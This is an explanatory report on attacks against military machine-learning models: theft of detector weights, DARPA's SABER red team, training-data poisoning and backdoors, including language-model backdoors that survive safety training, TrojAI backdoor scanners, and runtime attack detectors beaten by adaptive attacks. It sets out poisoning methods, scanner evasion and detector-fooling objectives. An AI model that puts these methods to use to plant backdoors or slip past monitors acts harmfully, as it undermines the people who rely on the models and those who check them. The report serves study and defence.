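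A vendor can keep part of the detector on its own servers, limit the number of queries and look for customers who submit thousands of near-identical files. An isolated military network can't use those servers, so it needs a copy of the whole detector. The force could ask the vendor for a private version trained on extra files. Judging by the RAND figures, this might not help much, because a model trained on mostly the same data would be similar to the one on sale.

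A network detector's baseline of normal traffic is harder to obtain. An intruder could buy the same monitoring product but would have to train it on other traffic, so it would learn a different baseline. The defenders' baseline is the most important secret, and publishing the product's name would not reveal it.

The intruder may still learn from the defenders' reactions, such as a blocked connection, a disabled account or the disconnection of an infected laptop. A lack of reaction is much harder to interpret. If the intruder thinks there is a 50% chance that a transfer raised an alarm, and that staff visibly react to one alarm in five, then after no reaction there is still a 44% chance (0.4 / 0.9) that it raised one. The staff may not have reached the alarm yet, or they may be watching the intruder to find out more. Software that blocks suspicious connections at once stops some attacks, but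 it also makes it easier for the intruder to tell what was detected and plan the next attack.

### Stolen models and captured equipment

An attacker can steal a model by copying its file or by training another model to imitate its outputs. Imitation is most useful when the original runs on a vendor's server, since someone who has the product can examine the original directly. If only cleared analysts can use an aircraft-detection model, an outsider can't collect the outputs needed to imitate it.

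An enemy can obtain the model by capturing equipment that runs it. A reconnaissance drone that has to identify vehicles while out of radio contact must store the weights on board, and it may crash in enemy-held territory. A headquarters laptop may hold a complete malware detector. Encryption protects the stored file, but the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an enemy who captures it while it is running may be able to extract them.

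Most satellite image analysis can stay on guarded computers on the ground, which makes physical capture less likely. That advantage shrinks if the ground model and a drone model are trained on the same data. An opponent who shot down one drone and recovered its model would then have a good stand-in for the ground model. Separate training data would reduce the risk, but labelled pictures of rare aircraft are too scarce to divide easily.

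An opponent who has the model's weights can also test an attack before using it. A patch designed on a stand-in model may work, but the opponent can't be sure until the satellite passes and may not know even then. With the real model, the opponent can discard patterns that fail and estimate how often the best one succeeds. Being able to test could matter more to the decision to use an attack than the modest difference in success rates that RAND measured. These tests cover only the software, so the opponent still has to test the effects of printing, haze and distance.

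### DARPA's SABER programme

In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA noted that researchers who attack a model often start with its weights without asking how an enemy would get them. The two-year programme is to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The team is to attack military AI in realistic exercises by physical, electronic and cyber means, as well as with computed inputs. The call explicitly allows the team to extract weights from a fielded system to improve a later attack.

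DARPA writes on the programme's web page, *SABER*, that "the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown". It says this is because the military has only a limited ability to assess deployed systems for these weaknesses and nobody has practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. This lack of evidence is consistent with both the view that the danger is serious and the view that researchers have exaggerated it.

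The first exercise uses a self-driving ground vehicle on rough terrain. Its sensors probably include ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The red team tries to lower the vehicle's average speed by interfering with its perception. The second exercise uses rotary-wing drones with ordinary and probably thermal cameras, and the red team tries to make their reconnaissance or strike missions fail. Each exercise lasts nine months and has four week-long experiments. The first experiment establishes a baseline with existing tools.

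DARPA said in the call for proposals that the red team would receive no model weights, database passwords or ready-made backdoors in advance. It added in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the experiments would compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. It didn't define hidden-box access, but the questioner had called it "no box", which suggests that the team can't even query the model. The experiments could provide something like RAND's comparison for real vehicles in changing light and weather.

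Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the programme's manager, sets out how DARPA will score the red team:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The θ weights set the importance of each term and add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team.

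Suppose the three terms count equally and an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so that P is 0.5. If the team has the model's weights and needs little time or money, with T and C both at 0.2, R is about 3.3. If the team has to work without the weights, and T rises to 0.8 and C to 0.5, R falls to about 1.7, although the vehicle slows down just as much. Unlike RAND's accuracy figures, the measure can therefore show whether secrecy makes an attack slower and more expensive even when secrecy doesn't prevent it.

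DARPA awarded several contracts in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports February awards of $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million to BAE Systems. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. It is leading the development of physical attack techniques. BAE's contract runs from February 2026 to the end of January 2028, according to the contract-data service HigherGov (2026). If DARPA counts the programme's months from the start of that contract, the ground exercise should last from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027.

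No results appear to be public as of early October 2026, and they may stay secret because participants in the exercises need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. The programme isn't meant to develop defences, although the red team will share feedback with the people who run the systems it attacks.

SABER doesn't test satellite imagery, malware detection or network defence. A drone's camera model is the closest it comes to a model that finds aircraft in satellite images, but the drone flies much lower than a satellite and takes many pictures of the same object from different angles. The red team may break into computers to reach a vehicle's model, but DARPA won't measure whether a learned detector catches the malware or the intruder. Results from vehicles could show how much a red team gains from seeing a model's weights, but they would not give a success rate for attacks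 on malware detectors, which the opponent can buy, or on network detectors, where the opponent mostly has to guess what the model has learned.

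## Backdoors planted during training, and whether they can be found

An attacker who can add or alter a model's training examples can plant a backdoor that does nothing until a particular trigger appears in an input. Because the attacker chooses the trigger, they don't have to guess what the model has learned.

### How a few examples plant a backdoor

The imaginary malware detector from earlier gives a certain keylogger a score of 1.0 and raises an alarm at 0.6. Suppose its developer retrains it on 10,000 files, and an attacker has supplied 100 of them. These 100 files are malicious but labelled "harmless", and each contains the same meaningless string. Apart from the string, they resemble other malware, so the training software can only reduce the error on them without creating errors elsewhere by giving the string a negative weight. No other file contains the string, so the rest of the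 training data doesn't raise that weight again. If the weight settles at −0.5, the keylogger's author can add the string to lower its score to 0.5, which is too low to raise an alarm.

Correctly labelled files can plant the same backdoor. The attacker adds the string to harmless files, and the model learns to treat it as a sign that a file is harmless. This is less efficient than using mislabelled files, because the model would classify most of these files correctly anyway, so training has little error to reduce by learning the string.

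Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because few or none of the test examples contain the trigger. If 10 of 10,000 test images contained it and the model got all ten wrong, accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. The test is even less likely to reveal the backdoor if the developer sets aside a random tenth of the poisoned dataset for testing. That tenth will include about ten of the mislabelled files, and the test will count the model's wrong answers on them as correct because they match the wrong labels.

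A trigger can also be something that already exists in the world. The web page for *TrojAI*, the backdoor research programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, gives the example of a model that separates possible soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian by mislabelling some of the training pictures, without editing any.

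Attackers can plant a backdoor by altering a very small share of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, cites successful attacks that altered 1% of the data and others that altered as little as 0.005%.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data. In the 2025 experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the larger models learned from far more text. The largest commercial models are well beyond that range, although ExecutiveGov describes the result as applying to a model "of any size".

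That backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is also an easy behaviour to plant. Another study cited by Reese and colleagues poisoned the general text from which language models first learn, then checked which backdoors survived the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Three of four kinds survived when 0.1% of the text was poisoned, and one that just made the model useless survived at 0.001%. So 250 documents may not be enough to make a model misreport one type of aircraft and behave normally otherwise.

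### Imagery, malware feeds and recorded traffic

A company that labels satellite images could cause an aircraft detector to miss bombers with a certain wing marking by leaving out the boxes around them. If the collection shows only 2,000 bombers, leaving out 1% of their boxes means 20 omissions, which look like ordinary oversights. A second company that labelled the same images would probably find most of the missing boxes. The marking must also appear in the training images, so the opponent has to paint some aircraft in advance or get edited pictures into the collection.

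Attackers can get edited images into training data through open datasets. Some large collections are spread over many web servers, whose owners sometimes let their domain names expire. Reese and colleagues describe a 2023 conference talk pointing out that an attacker could buy such a domain and replace the images on it. Developers who still trusted the address would download the replacements. Even a force that trains only on its own satellite images may send them to an outside company for labelling.

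Shared malware feeds are easier to poison because anyone can submit files. An attacker can upload harmless programs that contain the trigger. Antivirus products will find nothing wrong with them, and the people who build the dataset will then label them harmless. Those labels are correct, so checking them won't reveal the attack. Poisoning 1% of a collection the size of EMBER2024, which has 3.2 million files, would take 32,000 uploads. A script could produce that many, but uploading so many similar programs at once might attract attention.

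An attacker must already be inside the network to poison recorded traffic. Developers tend to treat this traffic as harmless unless they know of an attack in it. An intruder could therefore add a distinctive byte pattern to innocent-looking connections during the recording and use the same pattern later when stealing files. On a network with ten million connections a day, poisoning 0.1% of them would take 10,000 connections a day, or about one every nine seconds from a single machine. The intruder needs access only during the recording, whereas someone who slowly raises a detector's baseline must continue for weeks. Such a backdoor would be most useful to a group that expects to lose its access and return.

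### Backdoors in downloaded models

Developers with few labelled images of bombers often start from a model that somebody else trained on ordinary photographs, then continue training it on their own images. The first study of backdoors, from 2017, found that a backdoor in an image classifier could survive this further training. Reese and colleagues considered an attacker who takes a popular model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, plants a backdoor in it and uploads the result under a similar name. Researchers have demonstrated a version of this attack with a language model they called PoisonGPT.

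An attacker may not need to train a model to plant a backdoor in it. The BadEdit method directly changes selected weights of a language model, using 15 ordinary examples and a poisoned version of each. In tests on two models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights, the trigger often worked nearly every time, and performance on normal text hardly changed. Even checking all the original training data would not reveal such a backdoor.

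### The TrojAI tests

A buyer who can't inspect the training data has to inspect the finished model. IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 to find out whether software could do this. The test teams trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Four groups of researchers wrote scanners, which examined a model before anyone used it and reported the probability that it contained a backdoor. The US standards institute NIST ran the scanners without internet access on models the researchers had not seen, so that the researchers could not analyse the models by hand.

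At first the programme ranked scanners mainly by cross-entropy. If a scanner reports a probability p, its error is

−ln(p) for a backdoored model, and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one.

A scanner that always answers 0.5 has an average error of 0.69, and the target in the earlier rounds was half that, 0.345. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor produces an error of 2.3, and giving it a probability of 1 produces an infinite error. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without finding more backdoors. The programme later switched to the AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for a scanner that guesses.

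### Looking for traces in the weights

Some scanners examine a model's weights without running it. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) uses only the last layer, where each class has its own row of weights, and tests this approach on models from TrojAI. If a trigger is to make the model label any image "civilian lorry", that class must score highest whatever else the image contains, so its weights tend to be larger than those of other classes.

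A simple outlier test can find such a row. Suppose a model has ten classes, nine rows have average weights between 0.01 and 0.03, and the lorry row has 0.09. The test divides the gap between the suspect and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

Q = (0.09 − 0.03) / (0.09 − 0.01) = 0.75

With ten values, a Q above roughly 0.47 is unusual enough to justify suspicion. The trace is clearest when the trigger works on every kind of image. A trigger that only makes the model label bombers as lorries requires a smaller change to the lorry row.

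Other scanners learn the traces of a backdoor from models known to be clean or backdoored. They compute statistics for each layer, such as the mean, spread and largest values, and train a classifier on them. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) instead describes a classifier that takes the weights themselves as input and requires no knowledge of the trigger.

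Two networks can do the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so their weights don't line up. The researchers dealt with this problem by sorting the weights in each layer by size. For small digit-recognition networks that started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For one group of road-sign classifiers whose weights were already aligned, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, because sorting discards information about position.

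A buyer with a single aircraft-detection model has no collection of models known to be clean or backdoored to learn from, and would have to train its own. TrojAI's simpler image models took 5 to 10 hours each on one graphics processor, so training 100 of them on eight processors would take three to five days, which a defence ministry can afford. It is harder to make the practice backdoors resemble the one an opponent would use, and a backdoor is easier to hide in a larger model.

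### Reconstructing the trigger

The other family of scanners tries to compute the trigger. The scanner takes some clean images and searches for a small pattern that makes the model put all of them in one class. In a common form of the method, it minimises

Σ L(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ‖m‖

Here x is a clean image, p is the pattern, and m is a mask that sets where the pattern covers the image. The loss L is small when the model f gives the suspected class t, and the λ term penalises a large mask. The scanner repeats this for every class. If most classes need a pattern that covers 15% of the image but one needs only 1%, the model probably has a backdoor to that class.

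The search is slow, especially for object detectors, because a backdoor might make the detector mistake any class of object for any other or miss it entirely. Older scanners took about 50 hours per model on average, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University wrote ODSCAN, which first narrows the search to the most likely pairs of classes and finishes in a few hundred seconds.

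A reconstructed trigger is better evidence of a backdoor than an odd row of weights, because the buyer can test it by pasting it into new images. But the calculation that reconstructs a trigger closely resembles the one that produces an adversarial patch, and patches work on clean models too. On clean object detectors, they can succeed more than half the time. Real triggers are sometimes hard to reconstruct exactly, and the approximations may succeed only 50% to 70% of the time, so it can be difficult to tell an approximate trigger from an adversarial patch.

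Attackers can also prepare for this type of scanner. GRASP, a method from TrojAI researchers, changes how the backdoor is trained so that the trigger still works but gradients no longer lead the scanner to it.

### Results for images, files and traffic

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach, with cross-entropy in brackets. The number of models includes those the teams received for practice.

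| Task model and round | Models | Weights | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 432 | 0.96 (0.26) | 0.96 (0.17) |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 486 | 0.75 (0.64) | 0.93 (0.28) |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 360 | 0.99 (0.15) | – |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 360 | 0.99 (0.11) | 0.99 (0.29) |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 144 | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.71 (0.65) |

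The 0.72 for network traffic comes from a round that the report labels "Malware Detection III", but the round's place in the sequence suggests that it covered network traffic.

No round was devoted to satellite images, so object detection is the closest equivalent to the aircraft finder. The triggers were coloured or textured patches that made a model miss an object, mislabel it, put its bounding box in the wrong place or report an object that wasn't there. In one example, a patch on a single zebra made the model miss that zebra but still detect the rest of the herd. A backdoor that hides one marked bomber on a full airfield would work the same way.

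ODSCAN reports an average accuracy of 94% on 594 models, about half of them backdoored. A ministry would expect a far smaller share of its own models to be backdoored. If it checks 200 models and one has a backdoor, a scanner that is right 94% of the time would probably find it but would also flag about 12 clean models. That may be acceptable, since staff can spend days on each suspect model.

The malware results look excellent, but the task models were small. The PDF malware detectors were networks of two to seven layers that took 135 measurements of each document as input. To poison them, the test team found the measurements that most influenced a clean model, chose 3 to 30 of them as the trigger, and set these to very common or very rare values in some of the harmless training documents. The labels stayed correct, as they would if an attacker submitted harmless files to a public feed.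 The team kept only altered measurements that a real PDF could have.

The Android models worked similarly, with triggers made of permissions and hardware requests that any app can declare. Their data came from apps collected between 2010 and 2012. Many practical malware detectors, including the EMBER2024 model, use decision trees instead of neural networks. Trees have no layers of weights to compare and no gradient to follow, so neither type of scanner would work on them without changes.

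Backdoors in the traffic models were much harder to find. These models read the first 784 bytes of a network session as a 28-by-28 greyscale image and decided whether infected machines were receiving commands. The test team put the triggers in the packets' payload so that the traffic remained valid. An AUC of about 0.7 is better than guessing, but the hidden test set had only 48 models, so the margin of error is roughly 0.15 either way if half were backdoored. The weight-based scanner's cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always giving a probability of 0.5, so it was sometimes confidently wrong.

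In March 2024 the programme added 480 traffic models trained on data with randomised addresses, because models could otherwise learn the addresses instead of the behaviour. A round in August 2024 used 1,044 models that identified the packer used on a Windows file, not whether the file was malicious.

### Scanners on unfamiliar models

NIST took scanners from three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's scanner from the middle round did well on that round but poorly on the other two. A different team's scanner from the last round did well on that round and the first, and reasonably on the second. Some teams' scanners therefore became more general with practice, even though all three rounds involved the same kind of task.

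In the first object detection round, which used two model designs and one dataset, the linear weight method reached an AUC of 0.96. In the second, which used several of each, it reached at best 0.56, even with 121 practice models from the new round. Trigger reconstruction fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. A ministry that buys aircraft detection models from several suppliers is in a position closer to the second round, so it should prefer trigger reconstruction despite the extra computing time.

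Backdoor scanners sometimes work on unfamiliar models. One scanner for game-playing agents measured how strongly small changes in what an agent saw affected its choices. It had an AUC of 99% in one simulated world and 98% in another without any adjustment. But methods developed for image models often failed on language models until researchers substantially reworked them.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

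Scanners sometimes find triggers that no attacker planted. A model may learn a shortcut from clean data, for example that cows stand on grass, and Reese and colleagues call the resulting weakness a natural trojan. If every training picture of a bomber shows it on pale concrete, an aircraft detector may rely on the concrete. An opponent who discovers this could hide a bomber by parking it on dark matting, without tampering with the training data.

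Purdue's Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. If a scanner finds a patch that makes a model classify bombers as transport aircraft, Ex-Ray identifies the internal features that normally distinguish the two classes and checks whether the patch changes those features. If it does, the patch probably imitates a transport aircraft. If it changes other features, somebody may have planted it. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17% to 41%.

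Whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally matters a great deal to an investigator looking for a saboteur, but less to an analyst who relies on the aircraft count, because an opponent can exploit either kind. TrojAI's test team trained its models to resist adversarial examples as far as was practical, partly to reduce natural triggers. A supplier may not do this, so scanners could raise more false alarms on purchased models than they did in the tests.

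### Known cases

No one appears to have publicly confirmed that a military model has been poisoned. Reese and colleagues write more generally that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". TrojAI researchers ran their scanners on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

The recorded incidents are cruder than planted backdoors. Attackers have uploaded model files that run malicious code on the computer of whoever opens them, and spammers have tried to shift what Gmail's filter treats as spam. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by changing its code. These cases show that attackers can reach repositories, training data and training software. The lack of a reported military case is weak evidence of safety, because a force could miss a backdoor, or find one and have good reasons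 to keep it secret.

### Signatures, source records, tests and retraining

Digital signatures can protect datasets and models as well as single images. If a dataset's publisher signed a list of the original images' digests, a developer could detect images that were replaced after their domain expired. A developer who checks the signer's identity would also notice a backdoored copy of a well-known model published under a similar name. But the signature will still be valid if an annotator left out 20 bounding boxes before the publisher signed the data.

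Source records list who supplied and labelled each example. They are most useful after something has gone wrong, because the developer can remove everything from a suspect company and retrain the model. They help less with malware feeds, where one attacker can open many accounts. For traffic from a compromised network, the record won't reveal the attacker, because it will correctly list the force's own sensor as the source.

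Developers can also test a model on a holdout set, which they keep out of training and ideally collect from a different source and label themselves. This exposes poisoning that lowers general accuracy, but it can expose a backdoor only if the set contains the trigger. Testers could try likely triggers, such as unusual wing markings, but there are too many possibilities to cover. The PDF models use 135 measurements, so there are about 401,000 ways to choose just three for a trigger, even before choosing their values.

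Retraining a model from random weights removes a backdoor unless the new data are poisoned too. Many developers prefer to continue training the existing model on a small set of trusted examples, which takes less computing but is less reliable. In one experiment cited by Reese and colleagues, language models with planted backdoors kept them through several kinds of safety training. Training against adversarial inputs sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

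TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity:

F = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

A is the trigger's success rate and C is the accuracy on ordinary inputs, with 0 marking values before the repair and 1 marking values after it. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, F is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The best method for image classifiers scored 0.97 by correcting the network's internal signals while it ran, using 300 reference images. The best result in the language-model round was 0.52.

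Trying to remove a backdoor can also damage a model that never had one. One simple method, which deletes selected weights, left the trigger working 24% of the time in backdoored image classifiers and reduced the accuracy of clean classifiers to 51%.

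## Whether attacks on a model can be detected in operation

A model that passes every backdoor scan can still receive manipulated inputs once it is in use. An attack detector checks its inputs, or the task model's response to them, for signs of tampering.

### Five ways to look for manipulation

One method looks for statistically odd inputs. The developer runs many ordinary images through the task model, records the numbers its internal layers produce, and works out the average and the typical spread of each number for every class. If the model labels a new image "aircraft", the image should produce numbers close to the aircraft averages. A simple measure of the distance is

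d² = Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

Here hᵢ is one of the new image's internal numbers, μᵢ is the average for that class and σᵢ is the spread. Suppose there are two numbers, with averages of 4 and 10 and spreads of 1 and 2. An image that produces 5 and 8 has a d² of 2, while one with 8 and 2 has a d² of 32. The developer sets the limit so that few ordinary images exceed it. *GraphRectify* (2026) mentions a more elaborate version, the Mahalanobis distance, along with detectors that measure the model's uncertainty. A new camera or an unusual snowfall can also push d² over the limit, so an alarm doesn't prove an attack.

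Another method changes the input slightly and compares the model's answers before and after. Blurring an image usually leaves an aircraft recognisable but may destroy an attacker's finely computed pattern. If the aircraft score jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 after blurring, something in the fine detail was probably suppressing it. For a program, the equivalent is to remove text that Windows never reads and score the file again. The score of the imaginary keylogger with five appended office phrases would then rise from 0.5 back to 1.0.

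An attack detector can also test which parts of an input most influenced the model's decision. A model that finds aircraft should rely mostly on wings and fuselages, so an analyst has reason to investigate if a coloured square on the tarmac accounts for most of the result. In a malicious file, the same test might show that appended text outweighed the suspicious functions.

An attacker who can see a model's answers may send it thousands of similar inputs to find one that works. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes a defence called stateful detection, which stores past queries and compares each new query with the most similar one. A close match suggests an attack in progress. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that harmless queries can also be very similar. Examples include daily pictures of the same airfield and successive drafts of an office document.

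The last method compares the outputs of several sensors or models. If a radar image shows six large objects where the camera model finds none, one of the two is wrong.

| Method | Satellite images | Files | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd inputs | Possible, but new seasons and sensors look odd too | Possible, but new software looks odd too | Overlaps with the task model, which may already look for odd traffic |
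| Changed inputs | Blur or resize the image | Remove unused data | Few harmless changes to make |
| Reasons for the decision | Regions of the image | Functions and text | Sizes, timing and destinations |
| Repeated queries | Useful if outsiders can buy access | Useful for a cloud scanner, not for a copy the attacker owns | Ordinary software also repeats itself |
| Disagreement | Camera and radar | Static model and sandbox | Flow records and host logs |

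The experiments described below all used images or pictures of sensor displays, so the table's entries for files and traffic are inferred from how those data work, not from measured results.

### Explanation scores on a spacecraft

*Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation-based attack detector for a spacecraft that uses a camera to approach a satellite. The European Space Agency funded the work, and two of the four authors were from its research centre. The other two were from City St George's, University of London. The task model estimates the satellite's position and orientation from one picture, as nine numbers.

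A method called SHAP divides the credit for each of the model's outputs among the model's features. If the model normally estimates a distance of 35 metres but gives 42 for a new picture, SHAP splits the extra 7 metres into a share for each feature, and some shares may be negative. Scoring every colour value in the picture would mean more than a million features, so Wang and colleagues used 1,000 summary features from a late layer of the network. Each picture produces nine rows of 1,000 scores, one row for each output. In the paper, a second network reads the nine rows from a single picture in order and decides whether someone has altered that picture. Quadir, of the university's press office, instead describes this network as comparing successive images.

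Wang and colleagues trained the detector on 15,000 ordinary and 15,000 attacked samples, less a fifth that they kept for testing. Every attack used the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues, with ε between 0.01 and 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They then simulated three approaches to the satellite and reported that the detector labelled 99.21% of frames correctly. With photographs of a one-ninth-scale model in the laboratory, the figure was 96.29%. They still added the attacks to these photographs digitally, so the second test involved a physical satellite model but no physical attack. (The individual results in the paper's tables actually average about 99.5% and 97.8%.)

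The weakest attack was the hardest to detect, with detection accuracy of about 98% in the simulation and 90% on the laboratory photographs. Failing to detect it may matter little in the simulated mission, where attacks of that strength never made the spacecraft miss its target, even when they covered 20 consecutive frames. But weak attacks disturbed the position estimates more on the photographs than in the simulation.

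The paper gives no false positive rate. In the laboratory test, an attack had a 20% chance of starting and then lasted ten frames. If that chance applied to every clean frame, roughly 70% of frames contained an attack, and an accuracy of 96.29% is consistent with a false positive rate anywhere from zero to about 12%. The paper also reports no test against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that makes the position estimate wrong while keeping the explanation scores normal.

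The same group had tried the idea on drones in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One version of the detector needed more than 300,000 explanation scores at every time step. Another, which looked for sudden changes from earlier time steps, was faster and, according to Wang and colleagues, reached about 90% accuracy.

### Sensors that disagree at sea

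Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested sensor comparison on data from an uncrewed boat near Plymouth. One model finds ships in the camera picture, another on the radar display, and a third on a display of AIS signals, the radio messages in which ships broadcast their identity and position. The system checks whether other sensors report the same contact, whether the positions agree, and whether details such as the ship's size match. If AIS showed a large tanker but the radar echo was that of a buoy, the contact would fail the last check.

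Each check raises or lowers the model's confidence by a fixed amount:

C′ = C + Σ δₖ sₖ

C is the original confidence, δₖ is the weight of check k, and sₖ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The system keeps the result between 0 and 1. If a false contact has a confidence of 0.8 and fails all three checks, each with a weight of 0.3, its confidence drops to zero.

According to the abstract, the checks reduce loss by "up to" 35% for perturbation attacks and 100% for patches and spoofing, compared with the same model without them. Loss here is the average squared error in confidence, so a false contact with a confidence of 0.7 contributes 0.49.

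| Attack | Loss, baseline | Loss with checks | Reduction | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered radar and AIS displays | 0.50 | 0.32 | 35% | 0.20, image compression |
| Patch against the camera model | 0.25 | 0.00 | 100% | 0.20, adversarial training |
| One spoofed AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | 100% | None tested |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | 20% | None tested |
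| Five spoofed contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | 29% | None tested |

Ordinary JPEG compression did better than the sensor checks against altered displays, though Walter and colleagues object that compression was less consistent and can erase small, distant ships. The sensor checks' perfect result against patches came from attacks on the camera model alone. Those patches created false ships with no matching radar or AIS contact, which is the easiest case for the checks. The perfect result against spoofing applied only to a single false contact.

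All of these attacks created false objects, whereas an air force that wants to protect its bombers will usually try to hide them. The checks could help it do so. If a pattern hides a bomber from the camera model but not from radar, the camera model doesn't confirm the radar contact, and the system lowers its confidence in a real aircraft. Enemy bombers also don't broadcast their identity, so a rule that requires such a signal would lower confidence in all of them. In military use, disagreement should therefore prompt somebody to investigate, as in RAND's imagined contest, where Blue follows up a report from either sensor.

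### Ten detectors defeated

The case against detection goes back to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), in which Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers. Some detectors used a second neural network to recognise attacks, and others used statistical tests, blurring or random changes to the input.

They considered three attackers. The first doesn't know that there is a detector, the second knows its design and all its parameters, and the third knows how its developers trained it but has neither the finished detector nor the exact training data. Even against the first, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed. Attacks tailored to each detector beat all ten. Five detectors made the model no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple images. The third attacker could train a substitute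 detector on similar data and rely on attacks that fooled it to fool the real one too.

Two of the second-network detectors initially looked strong, catching nearly all attacks made with the one-step gradient method and about 98% of a stronger attack on handwritten digits. But on small colour photographs, they wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary images when catching 70% of attacks. Their early success against the one-step method is a reason for caution about the spacecraft study, which trained and tested its detector on that attack alone.

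To beat one of these detectors, Carlini and Wagner treated "attack" as an extra class and gave it the score

(D + 1) × M

D is the detector's output, which is positive for a suspected attack, and M is the task model's highest score for any ordinary class. The "attack" class scores M × (1 + D). If M is 5 and D is 0.4, the "attack" class scores 7, which is higher than M, so the detector raises an alarm. If D is −0.2, it scores 4 and there is no alarm. The attacker can use a standard gradient method to make a chosen false class score highest, which fools the task model and the detector at once. This attack succeeded every time. The attacker had to change the digits by only about 10% more than without the detector, and the photographs by less than 5% more.

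### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

There is a limit to how much easier it can be to detect altered images than to classify them correctly, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what an image really shows. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that resists all changes up to a size ε can be used to build a classifier that resists all changes up to ε/2.

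Suppose an attacker has changed a picture of an aircraft by at most ε/2. If the detector doesn't flag the altered picture, the classifier uses the label the detector gives it. If the detector does flag it, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the clean original is in that range. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector either raises an alarm or gives the correct label. The accepted picture is therefore labelled "aircraft".

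Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender repeats each binary digit three times, a receiver can detect up to two errors in a group of three but correct only one.

No computer could carry out the search for a realistic image, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr uses it to judge whether claims about detectors are plausible. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed in 2019 that their detector had 75% robust accuracy, meaning that under attack the system either correctly classified or flagged 75% of images. If so, the construction would give a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes half as large. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30%. Claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied similar breakthroughs in classification, which their developers had never mentioned. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

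The argument covers only the worst attack within a given distance, so a detector could still catch a less capable opponent. It also assumes that extra computing power, which the search needs in huge amounts, doesn't by itself make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr thinks this is likely, because robust classifiers seem to lack training data more than computing power, but he doesn't prove it.

The proof also needs a measure of distance in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. The usual measure of a patch's size, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't meet this condition. The result therefore applies to small edits an intruder makes to an image file, but not directly to a patterned sheet on a bomber's wing. A second sensor such as radar could still help, because it gives both the detector and the classifier information that the attacker may be unable to alter.

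### Adaptive attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often test their own detectors against adaptive attacks. *USAD* (2026), which presents a statistical test for altered images, and *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, set up the attack in much the same way. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · S(x + δ)

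The first term grows as the task model f's output for the input x moves further from the correct label y. S is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection.

Under this attack, the detector in *A Few Large Shifts*, used on its own, had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% at a false positive rate of 5%. The attacker had complete access to the model and the detector, so an attacker without that access would probably do worse.

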